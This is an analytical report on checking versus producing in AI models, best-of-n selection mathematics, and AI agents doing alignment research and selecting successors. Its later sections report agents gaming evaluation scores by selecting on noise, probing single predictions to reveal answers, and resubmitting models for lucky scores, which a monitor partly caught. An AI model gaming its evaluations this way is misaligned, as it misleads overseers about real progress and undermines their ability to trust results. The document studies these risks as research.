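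Christiano's entry for software holds up well as a claim about effort. Under the conditions he set, reviewing a change takes a fraction of the effort of writing it. The reviews by METR's maintainers show what happens when tests are the only check. The effort saved also depends on the standard the code must meet, and at seL4's standard there is no saving.

For papers in computer science and machine learning, the saving in effort is even larger, at around 80 to 1 on Leike's figures. It is less clear that reviewers can recognise *good* papers, as Christiano claimed. The NeurIPS committees agreed more often than chance, but they were much better at spotting weak papers than good ones. Conference reviewers also seldom have time for the code checks and replications he had in mind for machine learning. His example of a mediocre theorist who recognises an important idea remains untested, because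 these experiments looked at ordinary submissions, and few of those contain an important idea.

None of these studies covered physics or computer hardware, so those entries still rest on Christiano's own judgement. Hardware probably resembles software, including in the risk that a buyer's test programs miss a fault.

The claim that checking is easier than producing has the least support in philosophy, forecasting and alignment ideas. Machine learning reviewers share datasets, standard measures and common training, yet about half of the variation in their scores was subjective. Reviewers in fields with fewer shared standards are unlikely to agree more, though nobody seems to have tested this by having two committees review the same philosophy papers.

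## Models as checkers, and AI systems choosing their successors

AI models are easier to test than human reviewers because researchers can have a model do a task and then judge answers to it, thousands of times. The difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them is its *generation-verification gap*. When a model is better at judging, some training methods have it pick out its own best answers and learn from them.

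### Measuring the gap

A model's accuracy at checking answers can't be compared directly with its accuracy at producing them, because guessing succeeds more often in checking. A model that guesses whether Paris is the capital of France is right half the time, while a model that names a city at random almost never is. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore subtract the score that a checker could get without looking at the candidates. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so only accuracy above 90% counts as skill.

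In *When Does Verification Pay Off*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure how much a checker improves a solver's final answers. They imagine a solver that keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. The *verifier gain* is the long-run share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's own accuracy.

Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 36 right and 18 wrong, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are right, a gain of about 27 points over the solver alone. The checker's verdicts are correct 78% of the time. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts every answer has 90% correct verdicts but provides no gain.

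The gain is positive whenever the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Even a checker much weaker than the solver can meet this condition, so a positive gain doesn't show that checking is easier than solving. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 solver-checker pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found that it predicted the actual improvement well.

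### When a second model's check helps

Lu and colleagues compared 37 openly available models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Checking helped most when the model judged answers from other families and least when it judged its own. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

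One reason is that strong recent models already check themselves as they work. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. If an answer has already passed one check by a model, a second check by the same model is unlikely to reject it.

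Checkers also favoured answers like their own, and accepted another model's mistakes more often when the two models' solutions were more similar. The advantage of checking answers from other model families may also come partly from those models being weaker solvers, which leaves a strong checker more room to improve on their answers.

From 2023 to 2025, several papers questioned whether language models could improve their own answers by reviewing them, including *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet* by Huang and colleagues. That paper was about earlier models, but Lu and colleagues still found little gain when newer models checked their own work in a separate step. Models that reason at length do correct themselves, but they do it while solving the problem.

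### Why sudoku gains more than recall

Checking helped most on sudoku, 3-SAT and two sets of school-level mathematics problems, and less on general knowledge, science questions and matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues point to the difference, for puzzles, between exponential time for solving and polynomial time for checking. That difference is unproven, and has been doubtful for 3-SAT since October, but the explanation requires only that solving these puzzles takes a model more work than checking them.

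A checker can verify a completed sudoku from the grid alone, but to verify the answer "1648" to a question about a treaty, it must already have the correct date. Graduate-level science questions are like the treaty question if the hard part is recalling the right fact.

Freivalds' test is a shortcut for checking matrix products, although Lu and colleagues say there is none. The models in the study apparently didn't benefit from the test, but a short program that ran it would have caught almost every wrong product. So the measured gap depends on the checker's method as well as on the task.

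Davidson and colleagues found that facts can also produce a gap, but usually a temporary one. They invented 150 facts, such as "Hoibalbali" being the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models could tell whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the right one themselves. With more training, most of them learned to do both.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same three stages when asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When training data probably contained little about a fact, the models could neither state nor recognise it. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could also state it. They never fully reached the last stage for lottery numbers. A checker can therefore help with half-learned facts, but adds little on facts that the solver knows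 well or has never seen.

Models can also fail to recognize that an answer is out of date. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in the training data with a new version, the models stopped giving the old answer but accepted both versions as correct. A checker like that would approve a drug's outdated dosage as well as its current one.

### Better producers make less visible mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the solver and the checker separately. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered every problem 64 times, then judged a sample of answers from all the models, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible.

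As solvers improved, checkers caught a much smaller share of their mistakes and accepted their right answers only slightly more often. A likely reason is that weak models make obvious mistakes, such as skipping a step, while the mistakes that strong models still make tend to occur in otherwise sound arguments.

If a better solver's mistakes are harder to catch, checking can cancel much of the benefit of using it. In an invented example, a weak solver gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the checker catches 40 of them. A strong solver gets 20 wrong and the checker catches 10. If the checker accepts every right answer, ten wrong answers get through from each solver. The solvers' accuracy differs by 30 points, but the accepted answers are 83% right for the weak solver and 89% right for the strong one. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar with two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, where checking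 shrank the gap between the smaller and larger versions by 75.5%.

Using a better checker didn't always improve results. On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems also judged better, roughly in proportion. Almost any checker was good enough on easy problems, but on hard ones a checker was useful only above a certain level of ability. When the solver was strong and the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o added as little as a model with seven billion parameters.

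These models are all old now, so the exact figures no longer matter much. The pattern in solvers' mistakes matters more, because it suggests a fixed checker gets worse at catching errors as the work it checks gets better.

### Judging candidates and writing the test

A checker in these experiments receives a problem with a known answer. In open-ended work, somebody first has to decide what counts as good, and models do that less well. The models whose test suites accepted only 19–42% of correct programs were much better at judging programs directly, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false passes and false rejections.

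To see why, Chen and colleagues used a task that required no programming. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, they gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Models with 3 to 72 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.77 when they judged one word at a time, but between 0.26 and 0.48 when they had to list all the qualifying words. When the models instead wrote the rule as a small program, they scored about 0.99. So they could interpret and apply the rule, but they left out words when they had to produce the whole set at once.

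Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models found wrongly included entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can see an extra entry and challenge it, but confirming that nothing is missing means showing that something doesn't exist, which is also why a report that no bug was found is hard to check.

False rejections can be reduced, but the remedies need a solution known to be correct, which open-ended tasks such as devising a new company strategy lack. Chen and colleagues ran each test suite on a program they knew to be correct and discarded the suites that rejected it. False rejections fell from 58–92% to at most 5%, though only 5–39% of the suites survived. Correcting the expected results by running a reference program kept three to eleven times as many suites.

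Longer reasoning helped where the rule was short. It cut GPT-5.1's gap on the word lists from 0.26 to 0.01. On test suites, it cut the gap for one of Anthropic's Opus models from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1.

### Learning to write better stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, also found a gap between checking and producing in creative writing, which has no answer key. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write several stories for each prompt, compare them in pairs and choose the best. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, judged the chosen stories better than single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model twice the size.

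The researchers then trained the small model on its own judgements. A frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of new stories against a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria such as a coherent plot. When they trained on all the criteria in a fixed rubric at once, the model's reward rose steadily but its stories didn't consistently improve. When they trained on only one criterion, overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, while the score on that criterion kept rising.

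They added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the weight, so that the model had less time to exploit any one of them. Quality kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

This is good evidence that a model's own judgement can improve open-ended work, but weaker evidence of how far the method can go. The original model was weak, and people had written the rubric. The trained model still lost 72% of its comparisons with an ordinary model from the same family that was 3.5 times as large. On one benchmark, with Claude 4.5 Opus as judge, the trained model won 59% of its comparisons with the original but scored lower on the rubric (40.0, compared with 40.8 for the original).

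The gap may also shrink as a model learns from it. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the previous answers. They used the last answer as a guide for training, without any answer key. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the benchmark, while the gap shrank by 26–40%. Improvements diminished over repeated rounds of training.

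### What choosing the best candidate can gain

Suppose an AI system proposes n changes to a model, scores each one, and keeps the change with the highest score. A standard statistical result gives the expected improvement over an average proposal:

expected gain = r × σ × m(n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proposals' true quality, and r is the correlation between score and true quality. The last factor, m(n), is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

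The best of n scores lies m(n) standard deviations above the average score. Only a fraction r of that lead carries over to true quality, with both leads measured in standard deviations, so the winner is better than average by r × m(n) standard deviations of quality. Plant and animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a herd or crop will improve.

| Number of proposals, n | m(n) | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.1 |
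|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28σ | 0.06σ |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77σ | 0.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62σ | 0.32σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93σ | 0.39σ |

Using a fairly good score to choose between two proposals gains more than using a poor one to choose among 100. Adding proposals barely makes up for a poor score. With r = 0.1, it would take roughly 10^35 proposals to match the gain of 1.25σ.

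If the scoring errors are random, a better way to use extra computing power is to score each proposal several times. Averaging 33 independent scores would raise r from 0.1 to 0.5. Averaging wouldn't help if the error were the same each time, as when a judge always prefers longer answers.

The winner also looks better than it is. If the score is true quality plus random error, the winner's lead in score is 1/r² times its lead in quality, which is four times at r = 0.5 and 100 times at r = 0.1. A developer who reports the winning score without testing the winner again will exaggerate the improvement.

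The formula assumes that quality and score follow a joint normal distribution, that proposals are independent, and that r is the same for exceptional proposals as for ordinary ones. Several things can go wrong:

- The average proposal may be harmful. If it makes the model worse by 0.5σ, choosing from 100 proposals gives a net gain of 0.75σ at r = 0.5 but a net loss of 0.25σ at r = 0.1.
- Some proposals may exploit the score. If one in 100 does and always comes out on top, a worthless proposal wins 63% of the time among 100 proposals and almost always among 1,000. More search then makes the result worse.
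- The proposals may be near copies of one another, so that 100 of them offer little more choice than five.
- The easy improvements may run out, so that σ shrinks from one round to the next.

### Where cheap tests exist

Wei's verifier's law is a claim about training. He argues that being able to check solutions amounts to being able to build an environment where a model tries a task, gets a score and adjusts. His five conditions for an easily checked task fit the selection formula well, because fast checks that can run in bulk make n large and checks that closely track quality make r large. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five.

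He calls it a law, but verifiability has no unit, so "proportional" can only mean that easier checking makes training easier. The creative writing results suggest that training can partly work even when checks are poor.

Wei also says that AlphaEvolve, the guess-and-check system, can "overfit" to a single problem without harm. If the task is to pack eleven hexagons, only that packing matters, so the test measures exactly what people want. This doesn't apply when a system chooses its successor, because people will use the successor for tasks its tests never covered, and the tests are only a sample of what they want.

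According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI models already help develop their successors. The company published two experiments that year in which models did alignment research that a program or another model could score.

In the April experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem about how a weak model can train a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 of computing.

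The result held on new data of the same kind, but less reliably elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's production system, the half-point improvement was within the noise. They suspected they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

The agents also raised their scores in ways the researchers had not expected. They tried many random starting points and built on the luckiest, which is selection on noise. They also changed a single prediction to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations, but they found the agents' methods much quicker to understand and check than to invent.

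The August experiment had safeguards against some of this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each proposed method trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that damaged the model's general ability. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each failure was hidden from them entirely.

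For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They mostly worked in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Methods that the agents had tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise, which is a good reason to tune on several benchmarks.

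The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score and the human participants closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because people had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which the researchers acknowledge biases it upwards. If 150 methods were all equally good, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above their true quality.

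A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its failure, and it was one of these resubmissions.

A smaller experiment comes closest to a system choosing its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 scored more than 50 solutions with Petri, and the best reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples. However, the researchers also measured success with Petri, which Sonnet 5 had optimised against, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

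Chen, Wen and Kirchner make a broader claim in the title of their version for Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, than the paper does. The paper omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". They say the results may not generalise to open-ended research, and cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous where flawed human judgement lets their errors pass.

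### When the system has only its own judgement

Optimists can say that even a weak checker is enough for selection. Any positive r makes the chosen proposal better than the average one, and proposals are cheap. An automated researcher in the August experiment cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. The checker also doesn't need to be as capable as what it checks. Sonnet 5 improved a model slightly stronger than itself, and a small model judged stories well enough to train a better writer.

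They can add that r need not fall as models improve. Each new model is also a new checker, and Zhou and colleagues found that models which solve more problems generally judge better. Developers can use a checker from another family, average repeated scores and keep some tests hidden. They can also try a candidate on real work before replacing the old model, and they will learn more from that than from any judgement of its design. If people still find a method much easier to check than to invent, as in the April experiment, they can review the winning methods themselves.

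Sceptics can reply that in nearly all of these experiments, someone already knew what to measure. There is no benchmark for a failure nobody has thought of. Where a system has only its own judgement, r may be low, because models tend to accept mistakes that resemble their own. It may also fall as producers get stronger, because their errors become harder to see. With 100 proposals a round, a constant r of 0.5 would give a total gain of about 12.5σ after ten rounds. If r instead starts at 0.5 and halves each round, the total never exceeds about 2.5σ.

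They can add that selection also changes properties that nobody scores. Suppose the score has a correlation of −0.1 with how honest a model is when it doesn't expect a test. By the same formula, that honesty would fall by 0.25 standard deviations in each round with 100 proposals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner themselves worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. Each successor would then score better on the developers' tests, and the developers would see no reason to stop.

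To measure r and see whether it falls, developers need to know the true quality of many changes. With 400 changes, the estimate of r has a margin of error of about ±0.1, barely small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from none. Developers can collect 400 results in a few days if each takes half an hour on one computer chip. But some changes show their effects only after months of use, and by then developers may have replaced the model several times.
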